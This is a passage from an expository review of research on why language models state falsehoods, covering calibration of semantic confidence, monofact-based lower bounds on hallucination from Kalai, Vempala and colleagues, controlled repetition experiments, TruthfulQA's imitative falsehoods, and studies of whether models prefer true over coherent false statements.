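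The loss does not favour this state. With c = 0.6 and a = 1, multiplying the top class by e (t = 1) would lower the loss by 0.29 nats per question, about 13 times the reduction in the earlier example. But to get this reduction, the model would have to give more probability, from the first word on, to chains of reasoning that end in 72, and it can only find out that the answer is 72 by reasoning. The model's inability to produce the answer immediately is why chain of thought helps, and also why the mechanism behind calibration fails.

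Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder competition problems. After post-training, then, models that reason first can be either underconfident or overconfident.

### Testing the mechanism

A more direct test of the claim that models are calibrated when they can predict their own answers needs no correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues took five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and collected 50 answers to each GSM8K question in each of the three styles. They then added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable parameters, to each model and trained it to predict the model's own distribution of final answers, right or wrong, directly from the question. For the reasoning style, this meant predicting the answers that the model would reach by working through the problem, without generating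 the reasoning.

The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far the adapter's distribution was from the model's own on 2,000 held-out questions. This distance equals the adapter's loss minus the original model's semantic entropy, so it does not penalize the adapter for the model's real uncertainty. Across the 15 combinations of model and style, a small distance went with a small calibration error.

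The only combinations with large distances and large errors were the five with reasoning and one without, the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences. That last case fits the theory and qualifies the finding that size does not matter, because it shows that a very small model can fail even on direct answers if it cannot predict the content of its sentence. Otherwise, the correlation comes largely from the difference between reasoning and direct answers, and it was measured on one dataset and one family of models. Reasoning changes much else besides predictability, so the probe supports the mechanism but does not isolate it.

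### Limits of the result

A model can be calibrated even if it knows few of the answers. If it answers every question with a semantic confidence of 10% and is right on 10% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but nine out of ten of its answers are false. A developer could use low confidence to decide when the system should abstain, but calibration alone does not make it abstain.

The result also covers only the top class. In the example, calibration means that top answers with a probability of 0.55, such as Paris, are right 55% of the time, but it does not mean that second-place answers with a probability of 0.35 are right 35% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect calibration over all classes at once, because there are then too many possible adjustments for training to find and rule out.

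A further condition is that the questions resemble the training text. Strictly, the theorem applies to the loss on the distribution of questions used in the evaluation, and no developer trains a base model only on trivia. The researchers argue that a large and varied corpus contains enough similar material for the model to behave as if it had been trained on each dataset, provided it can also identify the kind of question. They expect this to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but they gave the model lettered options to choose from, which is a different task from producing an answer unaided.

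With 50 samples, a measured confidence near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and no measured confidence can be below 2%. For sentences and factual answers, the measured confidence also depends on the language model that extracts or groups them. That model can lower the confidence by splitting one meaning into two classes, or raise it by merging two meanings into one.

Semantic confidence is calculated from many answers to the same question, but a user normally sees only one, and that answer does not include this confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test whether answers containing "I'm 70% sure" are right 70% of the time.

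## Birthdays and other one-off facts: why a calibrated model states falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt told the model to give a day and month only if it knew them. The model gave three wrong answers, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, when Kalai was in fact born in autumn.

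Answers that change from one attempt to the next suggest low semantic confidence, which a calibrated model can have. A model that spread its probability evenly over 365 dates would be calibrated, because it would be right about once in 365 attempts, but it would state a false date the rest of the time. The researchers used DeepSeek's public app, whose model had already been post-trained. The theory below is about the base model. It explains why pre-training leads that model to state a date when it could abstain.

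### What the loss rewards when the answer is unknown

Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday. When the question comes up in new text, the writer states the date 90% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 10%. Nothing in the training text makes one day a better guess than another. The model then minimizes its expected loss by giving 10% probability to "I don't know" and dividing the other 90% equally among the 365 dates. This loss is 5.63 nats, and about 90% of the model's sampled answers are false.

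A more cautious model might give 90% to "I don't know" and 10% to the dates. Only about 10% of its answers would be false, but its expected loss would be 7.39 nats. The loss is lowest when a model abstains as often as writers do, even if the model doesn't know the date. Writers who mention a birthday usually know it, so they rarely abstain.

### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibrated models have a minimum rate of false statements. They consider a model that generates text without a prompt and divide its content into factoids, which are plausible pieces of information that are either true or false. One example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. No rule determines whether this is true, so a model can learn it only by reading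 it. Kalai and Vempala contrast such arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out from a rule.

Their proof assumes that each document contains at most one factoid, that the training text contains no falsehoods, and that false factoids vastly outnumber true ones. It also assumes regularity, meaning that, given the training text, all factoids missing from it are equally likely to be true. A weaker version of the theorem allows some unseen factoids to be more likely to be true than average, up to a fixed factor.

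The bound depends on the missing mass, the probability that the next factoid from the same source is absent from the training text. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but Alan Turing estimated it by the share of observations that occurred exactly once, a method I. J. Good published in 1953. The method works because an observation removed at random from a sample of n has no match among the remaining n − 1 exactly when it occurred only once in the full sample. The share of these singletons therefore equals, on average, the missing mass of a sample of n − 1 observations.

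Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 800 are about 40 famous people, each mentioned several times, and 200 are about people mentioned only once. Turing's estimate is 200/1,000, so about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about someone new. Kalai and Vempala call the fraction 200/1,000 the monofact rate. It is a fraction of all statements rather than of distinct facts, so it is 0.2 even though 83% of the 240 facts in this corpus appear only once.

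Calibration here applies to whole statements. Take all the factoids to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if that probability equals the average probability of those factoids in the source. Under the assumptions above, a calibrated model must give the unseen factoids a total probability close to the missing mass. Since it cannot pick out the few true ones, nearly all of this probability goes to false ones. With a probability of at least 99%,

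rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√n

Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the averages that calibration requires. If half the posts about lunch appeared only once in the corpus, a calibrated model would make up about half the lunch posts it generated.

The general lower bound on the rate of false statements cannot be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a very nearly calibrated algorithm whose rate of false statements never exceeds the monofact rate. It memorises the training facts, gives each the same probability, and spreads a total probability equal to the monofact rate evenly over all unseen factoids.

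### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues generalise this result by comparing generation with a yes-or-no task, the Is-It-Valid problem. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible but erroneous strings, with sizes |V| and |E|. Let P be the distribution of the training text, which contains only valid strings, and Q the base model's distribution. The error rate, err, is the total probability Q gives to strings in E.

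In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier must label strings as valid or erroneous. Half of the test strings come from P, and the other half are errors picked at random from E, each with the same chance. Any language model can act as the classifier: it labels a string valid if Q gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, and erroneous otherwise. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of test strings that get the wrong label. For every base model,

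err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term is δ = |Q(A) − P(A)|, where A is the set of strings to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|. It is the absolute difference between how often the model generates strings from A and how often they occur in the text.

The proof treats strings above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. These errors therefore contribute at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

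Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid strings that it labels as errors. If B is the set of all strings below the threshold, these mistakes contribute P(B)/2 to the classifier's error rate, and doubling that gives P(B). The model generates strings from B with probability at least P(B) − δ. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least P(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, is the probability that the model generates an error from B. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the bound.

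If the text always states a date, an unseen birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 puts every date below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels them all erroneous. It misclassifies only the correct date, which makes err_iiv 1/2. A is empty, so δ is zero and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 0.9973. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 0.9973.

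Suppose the model puts all its probability on one wrong date. Then δ is 1 and the bound drops to zero, although every answer it gives is false. A highly miscalibrated model is no longer guaranteed to make errors, but it can still make them.

The bound does not depend on next-token prediction. By the chain rule, generating one token at a time is one way to sample from a distribution over whole strings. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the errors to fitting the distribution of text, regardless of the order in which a model generates words.

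### Why training tends to make δ small

The link between δ and the loss comes from the same reweighting argument that tied the loss to calibration over answers, with A in place of the top class. Multiplying the probability of every string in A by a positive number s, and rescaling so that all probabilities again add up to 1, changes the loss to

L(s) = L(1) − P(A) ln s + ln(1 − Q(A) + s Q(A))

At s = 1, the derivative of this loss is

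dL/ds = −P(A) + Q(A)

Its absolute value is δ. If δ is above zero, some value of s other than 1 lowers the loss.

Suppose a model generates strings from A 90% of the time, but they make up only 80% of the text. The slope is 0.1, so the loss falls as s drops below 1. The loss is lowest at s = 0.44, where the adjusted model generates strings from A 80% of the time and the loss is 0.044 nats per string lower than at s = 1. Training should therefore make δ small if the network can represent the adjustment and the training process can find it.

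A bad model can have a small δ. For example, a model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero, because no string is above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues point out that δ is easy to estimate by sampling strings from the text and from the model and comparing the shares above the threshold. The text needs to be new to the model, because P stands for the whole source and a memorised corpus would not reveal the missing mass.

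### The theorem for arbitrary facts

Kalai and colleagues also add prompts and abstentions, which the 2023 theorem lacked. In their model of arbitrary facts, every prompt has one correct answer, drawn at random from equally likely candidates and independently of the other answers. The text contains this answer with a probability that can differ between prompts, and otherwise contains "I don't know", which counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that occur exactly once with an answer, divided by the number of training examples, N.

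The training text contains no information about the answers to unseen prompts, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were chosen at random after training. Suppose the classifier labels k of the 365 dates valid for an unseen person. The right date falls outside this group with probability (365 − k)/365, and a random wrong date falls inside it with probability k/365. These probabilities add up to 1 for every k, so the classifier is wrong half the time. Over all unseen prompts, 2 · err_iiv is therefore about equal to the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

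The resulting theorem holds for any training algorithm with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. Kalai and colleagues also give a perfectly calibrated algorithm whose error rate, again with at least 99% probability, is at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where |E| is now the largest number of wrong answers to any prompt. For birthdays, the smallest and largest numbers are both 364. The table shows the results for a singleton rate of 0.2 and δ = 0.

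| Training examples | Allowance for sampling error | Minimum error rate when δ = 0 | Maximum for the calibrated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | no bound | 0.241 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.200 |

With a million examples, the minimum is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.1179, or about 0.08. With a hundred million, it is about 0.18. In their introduction, Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. This is a good approximation for very large samples, but with 100,000 examples the theorem gives no useful minimum.

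The error rate is an average over prompts, weighted by how often each comes up in the text, so questions about famous people count for more. The calibrated algorithm memorises every answer in its training examples, including those it has seen only once, so the theorem does not say that models get singletons wrong. All of the algorithm's mistakes concern people whose birthdays it has never seen, and singletons matter because they can be used to estimate how often such people come up.

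### Ways to avoid the errors

A model that only repeats its training text makes no errors, since that text is all true. A is then the set of training strings. The model generates these strings with probability 1, but their share of new text is only 1 minus the missing mass, so δ equals the missing mass. With a singleton rate of 0.2, δ is about 0.2, which cancels the minimum error rate. Such a model can reach the minimum loss on the training corpus, but its expected loss on new text is infinite.

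A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors either. If the text gives an answer to 90% of prompts, δ is 0.9, and the loss is again infinite.

Whether a model states a falsehood also depends on how its answer is chosen from the probabilities. In the example where writers abstain 10% of the time, "I don't know" has a probability of 10% and each date has about 0.25%, so a program that always output the most probable answer would abstain. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns answers sampled from Q at a temperature of 1.

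Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know". They therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, and apply their result only to base models that fit the distribution of text. Post-training can make a model abstain more often, although they argue that most tests discourage this by giving no credit for "I don't know".

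### How far the assumptions hold

Real corpora contain falsehoods, and base models copy some of them. Kalai and colleagues deliberately chose the easiest case, error-free training data, as learning theorists often do for lower bounds. They argue that flawed data should lead to even more errors. This is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it for every departure from the ideal case. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that some complications of real text, such as several facts in one document, could lower the minimum error rate.

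Another assumption is that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when there are several, again without a proof. Multiple wordings also make singletons harder to count. A birthday that appears once as "7 March" and once as "March 7th" gives two singletons if strings are counted, but none if facts are. The 2023 theorem avoids this problem by using factoids, but it then requires calibration over meanings, which Kalai and Vempala say may be intractable to measure. Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues make such calibration plausible for short factual answers, though they tested only the model's top answer and the theorem concerns its whole distribution.

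The 2025 theorem requires calibration at only one threshold, so it also covers models that have a small δ but are badly calibrated in other respects. The evidence that δ is small in large models is still indirect. Besides the slope argument, Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4's good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, but that is a different quantity from δ.

The singleton bound also explains little about errors on facts that appear often. Kalai and Vempala note that the titles of articles and books usually occur many times, in reference lists, on authors' web pages and in catalogues. Their missing mass should be low, so there is no statistical reason for a calibrated model to invent titles, but models do. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none gave the right title or the right year. Kalai and Vempala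 suggest that limited capacity may be one cause, since a model's parameters also have to store many other kinds of information.

The Is-It-Valid bound also applies when a model is a poor classifier for reasons other than missing facts. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the two words before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability after both prompts, and likewise for "his mind". If the prompts are equally common, it is therefore wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence does not have this limitation.

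A better model can also solve some rule-based tasks. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3. The model reads the word as a few tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D. Reasoning would not produce an arbitrary birthday that is missing from the training text.

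### Experiments with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on data in which they controlled how often each fact occurred. They took records from IMDb, a film database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated the records at different rates, drew 10,000 of them with replacement, and trained a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before it. Such a model can produce a false record by joining the start of one true record to the end of another.

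As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the model's generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem predicts an increase, but the two rates were not equal. Miscalibration also rose, and the theorem's bound subtracts it from the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the model and the data, so they drew only qualitative conclusions.

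The researchers then deliberately made the models overconfident by repeating a small part of the training data. In the bigram models, giving extra weight to about 6% of the records halved the rate of false generated records in some cases. The monofact rate stayed the same because the researchers calculated it from the original data. They next fine-tuned four small transformers on 10,000 invented biographies with seven attributes each, such as birth date, home town and employer. In one test with a monofact rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training. In T5-Small, which uses separate networks to process input and generate output, this lowered the rate of false statements by roughly 40%.

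The result was different for two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of most current language models. Late repetition increased their false statements, and repetition at the start of training reduced them by only 8–10%. The intervention also had a drawback in T5-Small, where errors in completing prompts about the biographies stopped falling. With ordinary training, they continued to fall slowly.

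Miao and Kearns attribute the reduction to the model shifting probability towards statements it has learned with high confidence. This makes it more like a model that only repeats its corpus, and they warn that it may bring up the repeated facts too often. The experiments show that the predicted relationship can appear in trained models, but they used small models and invented biographies. The published version lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

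### Giving up calibration is not enough

Deliberate miscalibration worked in some of these experiments, which raises the question of whether calibration causes the errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a simpler property is enough to cause them. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. In the framework of Kalai and Vempala, a model can hallucinate only if it innovates, and if it innovates, it almost certainly will hallucinate.

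The argument uses the same assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Suppose at most one unseen statement in 365 is true, and a model gives 10% of its probability to unseen statements. However it divides this 10%, the expected probability on true ones is at most 10%/365, so it states falsehoods at an expected rate of at least 9.97%. Most of the 10% lands on false statements if the model spreads it widely, and all of it does at least 364 times out of 365 if the model puts it on a single statement. Miscalibration therefore reduces falsehoods only if it moves probability from unseen statements to seen ones.

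Das and Srivastava also point out that the framework defines truth narrowly. A statement counts as a fact if it has some chance of occurring in the source of the training text, and as a hallucination otherwise. If the source were Wikipedia, every statement in Wikipedia would count as true, and a correct statement missing from Wikipedia would count as false.

### Breadth and validity

Another line of theory finds a similar trade-off without using probabilities of this kind. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied a program that receives only valid strings from an unknown language and gets no feedback on its mistakes. As Das and Srivastava explain, a classic result shows that such a program cannot in general identify the language, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can eventually generate new strings that are all valid.

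The difficulty is breadth, the share of the language that the program can produce. Suppose the examples so far are 8, 16 and 24, and the language could be the multiples of 2, of 4 or of 8. A program that outputs only further multiples of 8 produces valid outputs in all three cases, but if the language is the multiples of 4, it leaves out numbers such as 12 and 20. A program that outputs every even number leaves nothing out, but some of its outputs are invalid if the language is the multiples of 4 or of 8.

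According to Kalai and colleagues, work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The cross-entropy loss favours covering the full range, because it penalises a model more heavily for leaving text out than for adding text.

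### When some unseen statements are better guesses

The regularity assumption suits birthdays but not science, because existing knowledge makes some untested scientific ideas more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a frontier of plausible candidates, surrounded by a much larger set of statements that are almost all false. Under the original assumptions, a model has practically no chance of making a discovery, defined as a true statement that the training data does not contain.

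Suppose every candidate on the frontier has between a 10% and a 50% chance of being true. A model that generates these candidates will then produce, on average, between one and nine falsehoods for every discovery, no matter how it divides its probability among them. The monofact rate also limits the total number of discoveries as a share of output. If the rate is 0.2, the model is calibrated, and the sampling error is negligible, discoveries can make up at most half of that 0.2, or 10% of the model's output. This limit holds only if calibration keeps frontier candidates separate from statements in the training data.

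Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the prediction by training models from two open families on data sets with different monofact rates. One task was to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and the other was to propose changes to DNA sequences that would produce a desired regulatory activity. An output counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Uzunoglu and colleagues report that higher monofact rates consistently led to more discoveries, and that the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. Repeating facts, which Miao and Kearns used to reduce false statements, may therefore also reduce the number of new true ones.

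## Common misconceptions: frequency in the corpus against truth

A model can repeat a popular misconception because it has learned its training text well. The corpus contains many answers to the relevant question, but they are often wrong. By contrast, a model gets an obscure birthday wrong because the date never appears in the corpus.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that have a high likelihood under the distribution of the training text. It contrasts these with errors that come from poor learning, such as GPT-3's answer of "14812" for 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Nothing in the training text favours that number, so a model that fits the text better should make fewer errors of this kind, but it should also produce more imitative falsehoods.

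### The questions and the scores

TruthfulQA is a test of 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 filtered questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without first trying them on the model.

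An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would score 100% for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. For the human baseline, one person with internet access answered 250 questions, and 94% of the answers were truthful and 87% were both truthful and informative. The largest GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, gave the best model result, with 58% of answers truthful and 21% both truthful and informative. The table shows four sizes of GPT-3 with the standard prompt. The last column is an average score from 0 to 1 on the unfiltered questions only.

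| Parameters | Truthful | Informative | Both | Truth score, unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 0.378 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 0.316 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 0.258 |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 0.284 |

Lin and colleagues found that larger GPT-3 models were less truthful, and they found the same trend in GPT-Neo/J, a similar family they had not used for filtering. Part of the decline comes from the scoring, which counts a reply as truthful even if it doesn't answer the question. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave the truthful reply that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was slightly higher for the largest model than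 for the smallest. The filter also put the largest model at a disadvantage, because it selected questions that this model tended to get wrong. On the unfiltered questions, the largest model did a little better than the 6.7-billion-parameter model, though still worse than the two smaller ones.

### Why the loss favours the popular answer

Suppose that, in texts about what happens when someone smashes a mirror, the answer is "seven years of bad luck" 60% of the time and "nothing, apart from the broken glass" 40% of the time. The expected loss is lowest, at 0.673 nats, when the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 0.9 and the false one 0.1 would have an expected loss of 1.424 nats.

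Lin and colleagues generated answers greedily, taking the most likely token at each step instead of sampling. If the true and false answers begin with different tokens, the model with the lowest loss would therefore give the false answer every time, even though 40% of writers give the true one. A small model that has not learned the link between mirrors and bad luck may give a vague, harmless answer instead.

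Another possible explanation is that the filter selected questions whose phrasing confuses models. To test this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question, turning it into ordinary trivia with the same form. In every model family, larger models answered these control questions more truthfully. Paraphrasing the original questions had little effect on the scores. Odd phrasing therefore does not explain most of the errors, though Lin and colleagues say that weaknesses related to meaning are harder to rule out.

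This evidence for imitation is indirect. A direct test would count how often each false answer follows such a question in the training text. That count may differ from the number of people who hold the belief, since writers often raise a misconception as a question and then correct it.

The decline with size also did not last. Lin and colleagues report that, on a multiple-choice version of the test, scores rose with size again among the largest versions of several later models, which had further training or more carefully filtered data. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, cite a follow-up study in which truthfulness first fell with size and then rose. They also note that many of the questions contain a false presupposition, so "no" is often the right answer. A model could therefore raise its score by learning to contradict the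 question, without learning any facts. All of these models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

### When errors disagree

The false answer about mirrors is the most probable one because the people who are wrong all say the same thing. Suppose instead that 40% of texts answer a question correctly and the other 60% are divided equally among six errors. Each error then has a probability of 10%, and greedy choice gives the correct answer even though most texts are wrong. The errors lose because they split their probability, just as "Paris" lost to "Rome" earlier because its probability was split between two phrasings. TruthfulQA consists largely of questions on which the errors agree, as they do about mirrors.

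True statements may have a further advantage because they support one another. The rules of arithmetic predict correct answers even to problems that are not in the corpus, while a model has to memorise unrelated mistakes one by one. A model with limited capacity might therefore learn the rules and treat the mistakes as noise. But a false system can have rules too. Astrology makes consistent claims about people's characters, and a student who always expands a(b + c) as ab + c is as predictable as one who does it correctly. Truth would therefore have this advantage over scattered errors but not over a coherent falsehood.

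In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this prediction on small transformers trained from scratch. Each corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, written out in steps. Every problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the corpus, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

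Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of probability, which is its probability divided by the total probability of the correct solution and every wrong one that the error-generating program could produce. A model that matches the frequencies in the corpus scores exactly 50%. Earlier work mostly used pair accuracy, which is how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a single wrong one. Pair accuracy automatically favours the truth when errors vary. If a model gives 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.05 to each of ten errors, its pair accuracy is 100%, even though the errors together also get 0.5.

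| Parameters | Random errors: correct share | Random errors: pair accuracy | One false rule: correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest model gave the correct solution a share nine points above its frequency in the corpus. Small models put much of their probability on wrong solutions that never occurred in the corpus, so their low shares for the correct solution do not show a preference for errors. In a related test with no wrong solutions in the corpus, the smallest model still gave wrong solutions a 36% share, and the largest gave them 0.3%. On a second corpus, in which each problem had either a correct or a wrong solution, the largest model gave correct solutions a 59.4% share,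 and the preference for correct solutions appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more.

Models of all sizes showed no preference for the truth when the false solutions followed a single rule. They preferred the true solution in slightly less than 50% of pairs, mainly because the false solutions were shorter on average. For solutions of equal length, the share ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%. Krestnikov found no preference in ordinary prose either. When half the paragraphs in a Wikipedia corpus had consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France", models preferred the original version in 46–49% of new pairs.

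The mixing ratio mattered a lot when the errors were coherent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% of pairs when the share was 70%, and to 90% when it was 80%. Random errors had less influence. With one, two and four random errors for each correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 56%, 45% and 36% of the time, while correct solutions made up 50%, 33% and 20% of the data.

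The cause of the preference is less clear. Krestnikov first attributed it to compression, meaning that models favour whichever system has the shorter description. Adding a second false rule had raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, which looked like a penalty for complexity. But the correct share stayed at 48%, so the rise came entirely from splitting the errors between the two false rules, and Krestnikov later withdrew the claim.

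The correct share was lower when the wrong answers were predictable. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, it was 54–57% when the program picked each wrong answer at random, and 43–45% when the last digit of one number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, a pattern the models could learn. This drop might reflect weaker arithmetic rather than a shift towards the false answers, and the correct answer still had more probability than the particular wrong answer in the corpus. A false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem also left the correct solution with 56% in the 86-million-parameter model, which contradicts the simple account.

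These experiments measure a departure from the minimum of the loss. A model at the minimum would match the frequencies and so assign 50% probability to the correct solutions, whether the errors were random or coherent. The nine extra points must come from the way an imperfect model learns, or from the measurement. Krestnikov acknowledges that the tests on clean data do not rule out a bias in models trained on contradictory data. For example, if such a model put some of the probability for errors on strings outside the list, the correct share would look too high.

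### Tracking who is speaking

A text usually contains clues about its source, and the loss rewards a model for using them. Suppose the true answers about the mirror all come from encyclopaedias and the false ones from collections of folklore. A model that can tell the two kinds of text apart gives each answer a probability near 1 in the kind where it appears, and its loss falls from 0.673 nats to almost zero. The model has learned which answer appears in which kind of source, but the loss has given it no signal about which answer is true.

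Joshi and colleagues propose that models group sources into personas, which are clusters that share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A truthful persona would include both a medical agency and a physics textbook, although they cover different subjects. A model could then infer from the context which persona produced the text and answer as that persona would.

Their first test used Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network, to predict whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully. The probe used only Alpaca's internal state before Alpaca began to answer. It reached an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, of about 65%, better than chance but far from reliable.

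Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after it. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help, so practice in answering questions cannot explain the gain, though learning to answer "no" might explain some of it. On 83 misconception questions from BIG Bench, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%.

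The effect of prompts is weaker evidence for personas than it first seems. On TruthfulQA, the prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest GPT-3's share of truthful answers from 20% to 58% without changing its parameters. But most of the improvement came from the model avoiding an answer. The share of informative answers fell from 98% to 63%, and the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

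Joshi and colleagues also created artificial training text in which they controlled the personas. Named agents wrote equations with invented operators, each of which had a true and a false meaning. In one version, some agents used the true meaning of nearly every operator and others used the false meaning. A small transformer trained on this text then predicted how a new agent would use a fourth operator, given how that agent had used three others. It predicted the true meaning if the agent had used those three truthfully, and the false meaning if not. This pattern disappeared when the training agents were each truthful about different operators. The model generalised truthfulness across operators only when the training text included groups of agents that were consistently truthful or untruthful.

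A model may even make use of one true or false statement as evidence about the next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculate how much this lowers the loss. Their training examples contain two statements, such as the capital of a country followed by the nationality of a politician. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise both have attributes picked at random from a large set A. Assume that the model has memorised the facts. If it ignores the first statement, it gives the true attribute in the second a probability of about ρ and every other attribute about (1 − ρ)/|A|. If it checks the first statement, it gives the true attribute a probability of about 1 after a true statement and 1/|A| to each attribute after a false one. The difference in expected loss approaches

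−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. Checking the first statement lowers the loss by 0.693 nats per pair when half the pairs are true, but by only 0.056 nats when 99% are. In the experiments, even this small reduction was enough for a one-layer transformer to learn to distinguish true statements from false ones. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps and at first predicted the true attribute in the second statement regardless of the first. After about 7,500 steps, a linear probe could separate true statements from false ones, and the model became less confident in the true attribute when the first statement was false.

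It is less certain that falsehoods cluster this way in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation would be labelled false even if the sentence is true, so the result is weak evidence that false claims occur together.

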